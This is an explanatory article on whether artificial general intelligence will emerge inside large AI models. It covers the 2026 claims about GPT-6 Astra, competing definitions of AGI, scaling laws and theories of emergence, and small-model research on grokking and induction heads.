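# Will artificial general intelligence emerge inside large AI models, and why is it hard to forecast?

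## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do or learn roughly all the mental tasks people can. There is no more exact agreed definition, and no agreed test. OpenAI and its competitors have pursued AGI mainly by training larger models on more data with more computing power. It is an open question whether continuing this way will produce a new, general kind of ability in the trained model itself, rather than better products built around it.

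### The claims of September 2026

Two executives said in September 2026 that AGI had already arrived. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on the social network X that AGI had arrived with Astra. His post also mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips on which OpenAI had trained the model, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Both men had a commercial interest in the claim, since OpenAI sells the model and Nvidia sells the chips.

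Brockman was vaguer before the announcement, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that the model before Astra, Astra itself or the one after it would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He added that OpenAI's founders had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but that it had not happened that way.

A week after the release, the AGI Society, a body for researchers in the field with its own conference and journal, examined both statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It observed that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. More basically, it found that researchers have proposed many tests of general intelligence since 1950, but none has gained general acceptance. The proposals range from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a person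 in conversation, to Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which it must do the jobs that people are paid to do. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage recently proposed a test of ten very different tasks, and they would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

The society compared Astra's results with these proposals. Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its measures of professional work. Nobody had tried Astra on some of the proposed tests, and the society's only evidence on Turing's game came from earlier GPT models. The society also warned against crediting one system with the achievements of another. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid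 flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model had generated the proof, and Astra had formalized and verified it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the society wrote.

### How developers make a modern system

When people call Astra "a model", they usually mean the result of three stages of work. Only the first two stages change the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine what it computes.

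Developers begin with pretraining. They collect a very large body of text and other data and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this step across trillions of tokens. No one programs grammar, chemistry or chess into the model, which learns what it does of them because they help predict the next token.

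The usual measure of progress in pretraining is the loss, the model's average error on data that it has not seen. If a text has n tokens, and the model gave the tokens that actually occurred the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then the loss is

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that a text continues with two tokens, "sat" and "down". The model gave "sat" a probability of 0.5 and then, having read it, gave "down" a probability of 0.125. The two errors are −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 and −ln 0.125 ≈ 2.08, and the loss is their average, about 1.39. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A loss of 1.39 amounts to guessing among four equally likely tokens, since e^1.39 ≈ 4. Researchers call that number the perplexity, and the loss is therefore also known as log-perplexity.

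A model that gave each of the two tokens a probability of 0.25 would have the same loss, but it would be worse at the first prediction and better at the second. Because the loss is an average, two models with equal losses can be good at different things, and a small fall in loss can come from a slight improvement on every token or a large improvement on a few rare ones.

Loss falls in a regular way as developers spend more computing power on pretraining. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to past training runs in order to predict the next one, and the simplest version is

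L(C) = E + a·C^(−b)

Here C is the amount of computation in the training run, usually counted in arithmetic operations. E is the loss that would remain however much computation the developers used, because no one can predict text perfectly from what came before. The constant a sets how large the removable part of the loss is, and b sets how quickly that part shrinks as C grows. If b is 0.1, for example, ten times the computation closes about a fifth of the gap between L and E, and halving the gap takes about a thousand times the computation. Fuller versions of the law have separate terms for model size and the amount of data.

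The curve is smooth, but it gives only the average error. The formula has no term for the ability to prove a theorem or run a project, so someone can know L(C) to three decimal places without knowing what the next model will be able to do.

Reinforcement learning (RL) follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks such as solving math problems or fixing code, and a program, a person or another model scores the attempts. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scaling law above covers pretraining but not RL.

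The last stage is the harness, the software around the model that sets its tools and memory and manages its context. The context is the text the model can read at one time, and it fills up on a long task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers, Astra can keep notes from one context to the next and search earlier contexts. A user who notices that the system now remembers last week's failed repair may think the model has become smarter, even though its weights may not have changed.

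The question depends on the distinction between internal and product-level changes. An internal change alters what the weights compute, and it remains without the surrounding software. A product-level change improves the tools, memory, interface or price while the weights stay the same. Brockman told Stratechery that whether memory sits in the weights or in a scratchpad is a detail, so long as the system can learn and adapt. That is a reasonable view for a customer, but the difference matters to anyone forecasting what larger training runs will produce, because a better scratchpad is not evidence about the effect of scale.

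### Three definitions of AGI

The best-known definition of AGI is the economic one in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI has also defined AGI more loosely as systems that are generally smarter than humans, as Information Age noted in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does. Under this definition, how much experience a system needs to learn something new matters far more than what it already knows. The foundation's current test, ARC-AGI-3, therefore puts a system into small games without instructions and counts the actions it takes to work out the rules. Astra needed fewer actions than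 the median person on nearly every level, but ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI because the games are closed and predictable, unlike the world.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed a scale instead of a single threshold in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. The scale separates breadth, the range of tasks a system can do, from performance, how well it does them. An "Emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general form; the Go program AlphaGo, for example, was a narrow Virtuoso. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as the Competent level, roughly the median human on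 most cognitive tasks, and adds that the first system to reach it will already be superhuman at many things.

A single system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) noted that the leading chatbots of about 2024 counted as "Emerging AGI" on DeepMind's scale. Those chatbots clearly did not outperform people at most paid work, as OpenAI's definition requires. A hypothetical model trained on millions of examples from every occupation could do most jobs better than the people who hold them, but need ten thousand rounds to learn a card game that a child picks up in an afternoon. It would meet OpenAI's definition and fail ARC Prize's. A model that could learn any trade as fast as an apprentice, but had not yet learned one, would do the reverse.

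The definitions also differ on physical work. The DeepMind scale covers cognitive tasks, so a system without a body could reach its top level. Whether that system would also meet the definition in OpenAI's charter depends on how much economically valuable work one counts as physical.

DeepMind's scale has drawn two objections. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel thought it too crude to treat breadth as either narrow or general, and proposed five grades of breadth instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that nobody has set a procedure for revising the levels or the benchmarks behind them. Two careful judges could therefore place the same system at different levels. Older uses of the term were loose too. Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that, by some older definitions, AI systems became AGI several years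 ago.

For a time a great deal of money depended on the answer, because OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, had written AGI into their contract. Under terms announced in October (Microsoft, 2025), an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, and would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies confirmed in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later they amended the agreement. The revenue share now runs through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft's licence to the models runs through 2032. The announcement (Microsoft, 2026) does not mention AGI. The companies did not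 explain the change, but with fixed dates they no longer had to agree on whether AGI had arrived.

None of the three definitions requires the ability to come from a particular source. Morris and colleagues left this out deliberately. The first of their six principles, as summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is to focus on capabilities, not processes. So even if a panel agreed on a definition and found that a system met it, they would not have settled whether AGI had emerged inside a large model.

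### Four possibilities

Four accounts of what scaling is doing are in competition, and different ones may hold for different abilities.

The most dramatic possibility is that, as developers scale up, a model suddenly acquires a mechanism that serves many unrelated tasks, within a narrow range of size or training. A mechanism here is an identifiable piece of the model's computation that carries out a particular function. Researchers call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody predicted it from the smaller ones. To show that a general ability had emerged, they would need a series of models at closely spaced sizes, all tested in the same way, whose scores on many different tasks rose together and well above the trend. The jump would also have to appear under scoring that gives partial credit, because steady progress can look abrupt when only a complete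 answer earns a point. The strongest evidence would come from finding the mechanism, disabling it, and seeing performance fall on all of those tasks.

Ability might instead accumulate gradually. Each larger model would be somewhat better at most things, through many small improvements in its weights, and no training run would stand out. According to Fortune (2026), Brockman gave a similar account, telling reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces and not in one big moment. Evidence for this view would be researchers repeatedly using smaller models to predict accurately, before training a large model, how it will score on each task. A gradual path can still end in AGI, but people who agreed about every measurement could disagree by years about when it arrived, because the date would depend on where they drew the line.

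Most of the recent change may also lie in the software around the model, called the harness. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* ("In Fact, AGI Will Not Arrive in the Way We Imagine", 2026), a pseudonymous Chinese commentary, argues that a model which gains memory, a browser, a company's databases and permission to act can suddenly complete whole jobs, though its weights have hardly improved. Testing an old and a new model, each in an old and a new harness, would show whether this is true. If the old model scores 20% in the old harness and 70% in the new one, while the new model scores 25% in the old harness, most of the gain comes from the software. The harness can have a large effect, since ARC Prize recorded ARC-AGI-3 scores for Astra of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

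Even so, when a better harness raises a model's score, it may be supplying something the model lacks, or it may be a form of elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has. Putting a weaker model into the same harness helps to show which. If the weaker model gains as much, most of the improvement comes from the software, and if it gains little, the harness depends on something in the stronger model's weights. Brockman told Stratechery that many of the written instructions OpenAI's staff had built up to guide earlier models now make Astra perform worse. This suggests that the weights matter more, but he gave no figures.

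Finally, today's design may be unable to reach AGI at any practical scale. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up AGI as a goal before the companies did, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than today's and would learn better from much less reading. Others point out that a model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so what it learns on the job is stored in notes rather than in the model. This view would gain support if scores on a class of tasks levelled off below the human range and stayed there through several large increases in computation, whatever the harness and training method. A plateau alone would be weak evidence, because poor data or a badly chosen test can also produce one. The evidence would be much stronger if a system of a different design then succeeded at the same tasks with no more computation.

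## Theories of how steady training could produce a new kind of ability

Because the loss is an average over many tokens, it can fall smoothly while a single skill appears abruptly. Suppose a test text has a million tokens, and a model can predict 100 of them only if it knows how to balance a chemical equation. Its average loss on those tokens is 3 without the skill and close to zero with it. Learning the skill therefore lowers the overall loss by 100 × 3 / 1,000,000, or about 0.0003. Nobody would notice this on a loss curve near 2, even though the model can now do a task it used to fail.

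### A smooth curve made of steps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that everything a model learns comes in indivisible pieces. Each piece is a fact or skill that the model either has or lacks. They assumed that training picks up the most useful skills first, and that usefulness follows a power law. If one ranks the skills by how often a prediction needs them, the frequency of the skill at rank k is

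p(k) ∝ k^(−(α+1))

where α is a positive constant and ∝ means "is proportional to".

The scaling law follows from this in one step. Suppose that each skill saves the same amount of error on every prediction that needs it. Once a model has learned the first n skills, the loss that it could still remove, R(n), is proportional to the combined frequency of all the skills it lacks:

R(n) ∝ (n+1)^(−(α+1)) + (n+2)^(−(α+1)) + … ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ k^(−(α+1)) dk = n^(−α)/α

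So the remaining loss shrinks as n^(−α). If every skill also takes up the same number of weights, a model ten times as large learns ten times as many skills, so loss falls as a power of model size, as in the scaling laws that developers measure.

When α is small, each new skill lowers the loss very little. With α = 0.1, doubling the number of skills multiplies the remaining loss by 2^(−0.1) ≈ 0.93, a cut of about 7%. The millionth skill would matter in roughly one prediction in 42 million.

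Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem made up of 500 small tasks. In each task, a network computed whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd or even number of ones. Some tasks came up far more often than others, following a power law. The loss on each task stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times for different tasks, while the total loss fell smoothly.

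The results were less tidy in real language models. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models, an openly available family of different sizes, on about 10 million individual tokens. The average loss fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of about 0.083. On some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest this is because most predictions draw on several skills, which the models acquire at different sizes.

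That explanation is hard to refute, since it can explain a sudden improvement as the learning of one skill and a gradual improvement as the learning of many. Michaud and colleagues said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything comes in discrete pieces, and conceded that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also did only one training run at each size, so some of the sudden drops could be noise. The experiment with 500 tasks shows that steps can add up to a smooth scaling law, but not that they do so in a language model.

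### Skills in combination

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) began with the fact that understanding a passage usually takes several skills at once. In the sentence "The councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," a reader needs grammar, the meaning of "because" and some knowledge of how councils and demonstrations work to tell who "they" are.

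Arora and Goyal first explained why a slight fall in loss can matter. They used a scaling law that other researchers had fitted to DeepMind's Chinchilla models, in which no amount of scaling can bring the loss below 1.61. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.86, so further scaling could remove at most about 0.25. Making both the model and the data ten times larger lowers the loss to about 1.73. This reduces the total loss by 7% but halves the removable part, and Arora and Goyal assumed that a model's errors of comprehension follow the removable part.

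Their main result is that halving this removable loss extends a model's competence from single skills to pairs of skills. Suppose the smaller model makes serious mistakes on 10% of passages and the larger one on 5%. If we join the passages two at a time, the larger model makes a serious mistake on at most 10% of the joined passages, and each joined passage calls for a random collection of skill pairs. The same calculation that guarantees the smaller model is competent in most single skills therefore guarantees the larger model is competent in most pairs. Halving the loss again extends the guarantee to sets of four skills.

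Ten thousand skills can form more than 400 trillion sets of four, far too many for the training text to include. A model that can handle even a tenth of those sets must have learned to combine skills in ways it has never seen. This is a real form of generality, but the skills being combined were all already in the training text. The theory also assumes that the test passages resemble the training text, so it does not cover the unfamiliar problems that matter most under ARC Prize's definition of AGI.

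Arora and Goyal expected competence to grow gradually, and called the process "slow emergence". But a task that needs many skills to work together can still have a fairly sharp threshold. If a job has ten steps and the model's mistakes are independent, its chance of getting every step right is its success rate on one step raised to the tenth power. A success rate of 80% per step gives an 11% chance of finishing, 95% gives 60%, and 99% gives 90%. Critics argue that many reported jumps are artifacts of such all-or-nothing scoring.

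### When scattered facts connect

Percolation theory, the mathematics of how random links join separate points into a connected whole, offers another explanation for thresholds. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, applied it to learning which things can have which properties. Suppose that a model's training data mention a man walking, a tall man and a tall lawyer, but never a lawyer walking. The model can still connect "lawyer" to "walk" through "tall" and "man", and infer that lawyers can walk. If the data contain few such links, most chains are short, and the model is limited to the pairs it was trained on. With enough links, small groups of connected words merge into one large group, and the model can infer many new pairs.

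When links between E things and K properties are placed at random, the large group starts to form at about √(E × K) links. Lubana and colleagues tested the idea with an artificial language in which each class had 90 things and 1,800 properties. By this formula, the threshold for such a class is about 400 links, or 0.25% of the 162,000 possible pairs.

They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on sentences in this language. The model learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it abruptly learned which subjects, verbs and objects belong together, going from failure to near-perfect accuracy, and soon afterwards it improved suddenly at unscrambling sentences. Its accuracy on descriptive properties stayed low until about 10,000 steps, then climbed steadily to 30–35%, more than the model could have reached by memorizing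 the pairs it had seen. So passing a percolation threshold doesn't have to produce a jump in performance, because the large group starts from almost nothing and grows as links are added.

Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, used the same mathematics to explore where the power law in the quantization model might come from. In Brill's model, two neighboring data points are linked if the same function handles both. At a critical density of links, the data form many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law, and each cluster acts like one of Michaud and colleagues' skills. Above that density, a single cluster dominates, so a larger model only approximates one function more closely and has no separate skills to gain. Even at the critical density, skills don't appear in sharp steps, because the model starts learning the next cluster while it is still improving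 on the last one. Brill tested the theory only on simulated data, so it remains unclear which case describes human text.

In both percolation models, what the model can learn depends on how the data are connected as well as how much there is. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) reports a similar result for networks trained from scratch on abstract sequence tasks. More varied data produced stronger signs of symbolic mechanisms, which support abstract reasoning. The same signs appeared in altered transformers and in much simpler networks. If this holds for large models, a developer who trains a larger model on more varied text cannot attribute a new ability to size alone.

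### The last sliver of loss

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (nost, 2021) set out the case for reaching AGI through pretraining in four steps. First, loss will keep falling as developers spend more. Second, it may fall all the way to the limit set by the randomness of text. Third, a model at that limit would have a large fraction of all human abilities, since it would have to continue a mathematics textbook or a debate between economists as well as their authors could. Fourth, models will gain intelligence fast enough along the way to matter in practice.

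The blogger accepted the first three steps and disputed the fourth. Most of the abilities that people mean by "AGI" might appear only during the last tiny drop in loss toward the limit. That drop could be so small that researchers would need far larger test sets to tell it from noise. Scaling would then lead to AGI in principle, but perhaps only after a hundred more tenfold increases in computation and data.

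In the quantization model, a great many skills can together account for only a small part of the loss. With α = 0.1, about 6% of the removable loss would remain even after a model had learned a trillion skills. But the quantization model also suggests that a mechanism serving many unrelated tasks should appear early in training, because it would improve many predictions. It could still come late if it were much harder to learn than other skills, or if it depended on many of them. Michaud and colleagues acknowledged that real skills may build on one another, but their calculation leaves out both possibilities because it treats skills as independent and equally hard to learn.

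nost also gave a reason to expect gradual improvement. Because the loss uses a logarithm, raising the probability of the right token from 1% to 2% reduces the error as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Training therefore rewards a model for becoming passable at everything before it excels at anything. GPT-3's arithmetic was the only sudden gain the blogger knew of when writing the post. A later note added that the preliminary results of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, included two tasks with sudden gains at around 100 billion weights.

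The post also predicted that language models would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning, and that little would come of it. Astra's FrontierMath score shows that the prediction was wrong for the systems developers later built. It does not refute the argument about the last sliver, because Astra was also trained with reinforcement learning, and the score alone cannot be used to work out how much of its ability came from lower pretraining loss.

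### A stricter meaning of emergence

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that a surprising score is not enough to call an ability emergent. They take their standard from complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts. An engineer can predict the flow of water from its pressure and density without tracking individual molecules, because the molecules' collective behavior can be described in a new and much shorter way. For a language model, the equivalent would be a small set of internal variables that explain and predict its behavior without reference to individual weights.

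Under this standard, suddenness is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. An ordinary program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last control loop, and then work perfectly, but nobody would call the result emergent. A possible example of emergence is a small network that was trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues were cautious even about this example, because another study had described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and they considered the evidence that the network relied on the representation to be weak.

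They also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they define as solving a broad range of problems with a few compact ideas, often by analogy. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any mathematician but cannot adapt its methods to a new kind of problem. By the same reasoning, a model could meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter without having emergent intelligence.

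Other writers use a broader definition of emergence. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a review that ranges from physics to computer science, calls a property emergent if the whole system has it and its parts lack it. McKenzie adds that nobody has established whether discontinuity or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for emergence. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that language models' abilities are already emergent because they arise from the interaction of many simple units and cannot be derived from the behavior of any one of them. But this is also true of a network that recognizes cats, which is Havlík's own example, so this standard cannot help to decide whether a general ability has appeared.

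A definition from July 2026 comes closer to something researchers could test. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls an ability mechanistically emergent if two conditions hold. As models grow, their internal mechanism must approach a form qualitatively different from the one in small models, and that mechanism must account for the score. In symbols,

H(s) → H(∞) and A(s) = Φ(H(s)) + o(1)

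where s is the scale, H(s) is the mechanism at that scale, A(s) is the measured ability, Φ is the rule that connects them, and o(1) is an error that vanishes as s grows. Zhao asks for four kinds of evidence: an internal feature or circuit that predicts the ability, an experiment in which disabling it removes the ability, another in which restoring it brings the ability back, and a simplified mathematical model that predicts the threshold. Induction heads, small circuits that continue repeated patterns, are one of Zhao's examples.

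Both definitions require researchers to look inside the model, but only Krakauer and colleagues require the new mechanism to be compact. A large model that replaced one sprawling collection of tricks with another could meet Zhao's definition but not theirs. Zhao's definition also doesn't specify what counts as "qualitatively different". More generally, according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), researchers who study mechanisms inside models do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description, so two teams could examine the same circuit and disagree about whether it was new.

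### What a forecast would need

A scaling law can be smooth whether a model gains skills abruptly, one at a time, or steadily refines a single function, so the law cannot show whether a general ability will arrive suddenly.

None of these theories predicts which ability will appear at which loss. Michaud and colleagues suggested forecasting a skill by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. That might work for a narrow skill such as adding three-digit numbers, but nobody knows how to count the times general intelligence would help. Arora and Goyal acknowledge that their theory cannot predict how fast loss will fall within one kind of text, such as mathematics or news, and so cannot predict the order in which abilities will arrive. In Zhao's theory, a finite model acquires an ability once its combined errors from imperfect training, limited size and limited data fall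 below the margin that the task allows. This threshold is definite, but using it to make a forecast requires already knowing the margin and the size of each error.

Researchers can make precise forecasts when they know which capability to look for. In an experiment described in *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), researchers fitted a single constant to five Pythia models, then predicted when a particular capability would form during the training of six others. All six predictions fell within the 25% margin the researchers had set in advance, with a median error of 5%. This counts against the view that this kind of emergence is inherently unpredictable, which the paper attributes to Lavie and colleagues. But the researchers had chosen the capability beforehand and could detect it inside the model. Nobody has identified a mechanism to look for in the case of AGI, or shown that one exists.

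## Experiments on small models

When a network is small enough to analyze in detail, researchers can save copies of its weights during training and work out when a particular mechanism formed. This research is called developmental interpretability. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares it to embryology, because it follows how mechanisms form and replace one another instead of dissecting the finished model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list it as one of six main directions in interpretability research. Much of it builds on two results from 2022, one from a toy arithmetic problem and one from language models.

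### Grokking

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained small transformers to fill in the blanks in arithmetic tables. The arithmetic was modular, which means that numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 97, for example, 96 + 2 = 1. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn that 5 comes after 4 only from how the two symbols behaved in the table.

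In the best-known run, the researchers trained the network on half of the table for division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. It got almost all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, where each step is one adjustment of the weights. It barely improved on the other half until about step 100,000, and came close to a perfect score only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this late jump grokking.

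The length of the delay depends heavily on the set-up. For this run, Power and colleagues left out weight decay, a common setting that steadily shrinks the weights, to emphasize how late the jump could come. The amount of data also matters. On another table, when the network saw only 25–30% of the entries, taking away a further 1% made it need 40–50% more steps. When it saw much more of the table, the training and test scores rose together, so there was no grokking. The network failed to learn one of the operations even when it saw 95% of the entries. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, later induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. A network can therefore improve suddenly long after its training score has stopped changing, but a delay of a million steps in a toy problem does not indicate how long the developer of a language model might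 have to wait.

### How a network learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what was happening inside such a network before the jump. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The method it learned is easiest to picture as a dial with 113 marks. To add a and b, one turns the hand by a marks and then by b more, and the wrapping around takes care of itself. The network begins by converting each number into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how many times the hand goes around as a runs from 0 to 113. The network then combines the two points using identities from school trigonometry:

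cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a+b−c)). The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

With a single value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one. If k is 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore used five values, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the scores. With equal weight on each, the right answer scores 5 and the answer off by 8 scores about 1.4.

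To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five waves raised the loss a lot, while removing everything else lowered it slightly, so the network relied almost entirely on these waves.

They then took two new measurements on the saved copies of the network. The first was the loss when they kept only the five waves, which shows how good the general method has become. The second was the loss on the training examples when they removed the five waves, which shows how well the network can do by memory alone. For the first 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training data, the network memorized. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, its ordinary training and test losses barely moved, but the two new measurements showed it gradually switching from memory to trigonometry. The test loss fell suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the general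 method was already in place and weight decay was clearing out the memorized answers.

This is the clearest case of gradual internal progress behind a sudden jump in a score. But Nanda and colleagues could measure the progress only because they had already analyzed the finished network and knew which five waves to track. They acknowledged that their measurements could not predict when the jump would happen, and that the analysis took a lot of manual work even for a one-layer network trained on one task.

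Modular multiplication shows how easily researchers can miss a mechanism. Networks grok this problem too, but for years their method looked like a messy mixture of every possible wave. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that it looked messy because researchers were analyzing it with the wrong mathematics. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of one base number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When researchers relabeled the numbers by their exponents, they found a tidy set of waves much like the one for addition.

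### Induction heads

Grokking happens on puzzles that researchers invent, but *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports a sudden change in ordinary language models. The change involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Suppose a text reads "Mrs Dursley smiled. Mrs" and each word is one token. A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Dursley" holds a record that "Mrs" came just before. When the model reaches the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, searches for a position with that record, finds "Dursley", and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. This rule works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence that the model has never seen. But learning the rule made models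 worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how much a model learns from its context by subtracting its loss at the 500th token of a text from its loss at the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 at first, rose to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period. Unlike most new skills, learning from context produced a visible bump on the loss curve.

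To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the design of the transformer. An induction head normally needs two layers, because it uses the output of an earlier head, and one-layer models showed neither the heads nor the improvement. When the researchers let each head mix information from neighboring tokens directly, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. They also switched off individual heads in small models. In the simplest models, which had only attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all the learning from context. They had no such test for their largest models. The evidence there was that the heads and the improvement appeared at the same time, based on about 15 saved copies of each model.

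Later work has weakened the link between induction heads and the ability most people care about, learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which hold a compact representation of the task, in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. Each model saw ten worked examples and then a new case. In models with more than a billion weights, switching off induction heads reduced performance about as much as switching off random heads, provided the function-vector heads stayed on. Switching off function-vector heads reduced it much more. Olsson and colleagues had reached a different conclusion mainly because they measured how loss falls over a long text, which is different from learning a task.

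Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads earlier in training, but no induction heads had started out as function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simple copying rule helps a model learn the more abstract mechanism. If they are right, the sudden change that researchers noticed prepared the model for the more general ability, which developed later and more gradually.

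### Sudden in training, but not in size

Induction heads appear abruptly as training goes on, but there is nothing abrupt about them as models get larger. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that they could predict when the heads form from two settings that a developer chooses before training:

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

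N is the number of training tokens at which the heads start to form, B is the number of text sequences in each update, and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. Doubling B increases N by about 55%. Across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, the predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986. Model size made no significant difference. Induction heads are therefore not an emergent ability in the usual sense, since small models have them too. They show that a new mechanism can appear suddenly during training, but not whether extra scale can also produce one suddenly.

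The mechanism also keeps changing after it forms. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked induction heads in three openly available models with about a billion active weights each. About two-thirds of the heads that qualified as induction heads at the end of training had already qualified within the first 0.3–2% of it. But many other early heads stopped qualifying and new ones replaced them, so only about a third of the heads in either group were in both. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a period in training when models scored worse than chance on a test with repeated names. They had learned to copy a repeated name, which was the wrong answer, but the mechanism that later suppresses the copying was still weak. Someone who examined only the finished model would see the suppression mechanism but have little idea how the copying mechanism had behaved earlier.

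### Luck and model size

Most researchers who study scaling train only one model of each size. The result depends partly on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data, and they can't measure that effect from a single run. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) therefore trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes, identical except for the seed. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

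At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As the networks got larger, the share of successes grew gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained one network at each size could see either a sudden jump or steady improvement, depending on the seed. If the chance of success is 30%, 50% and 70% at three sizes, someone who trains one network at each has about a one in four chance of seeing two failures followed by a success. A researcher who saw this might well report that the ability emerged at the largest size.

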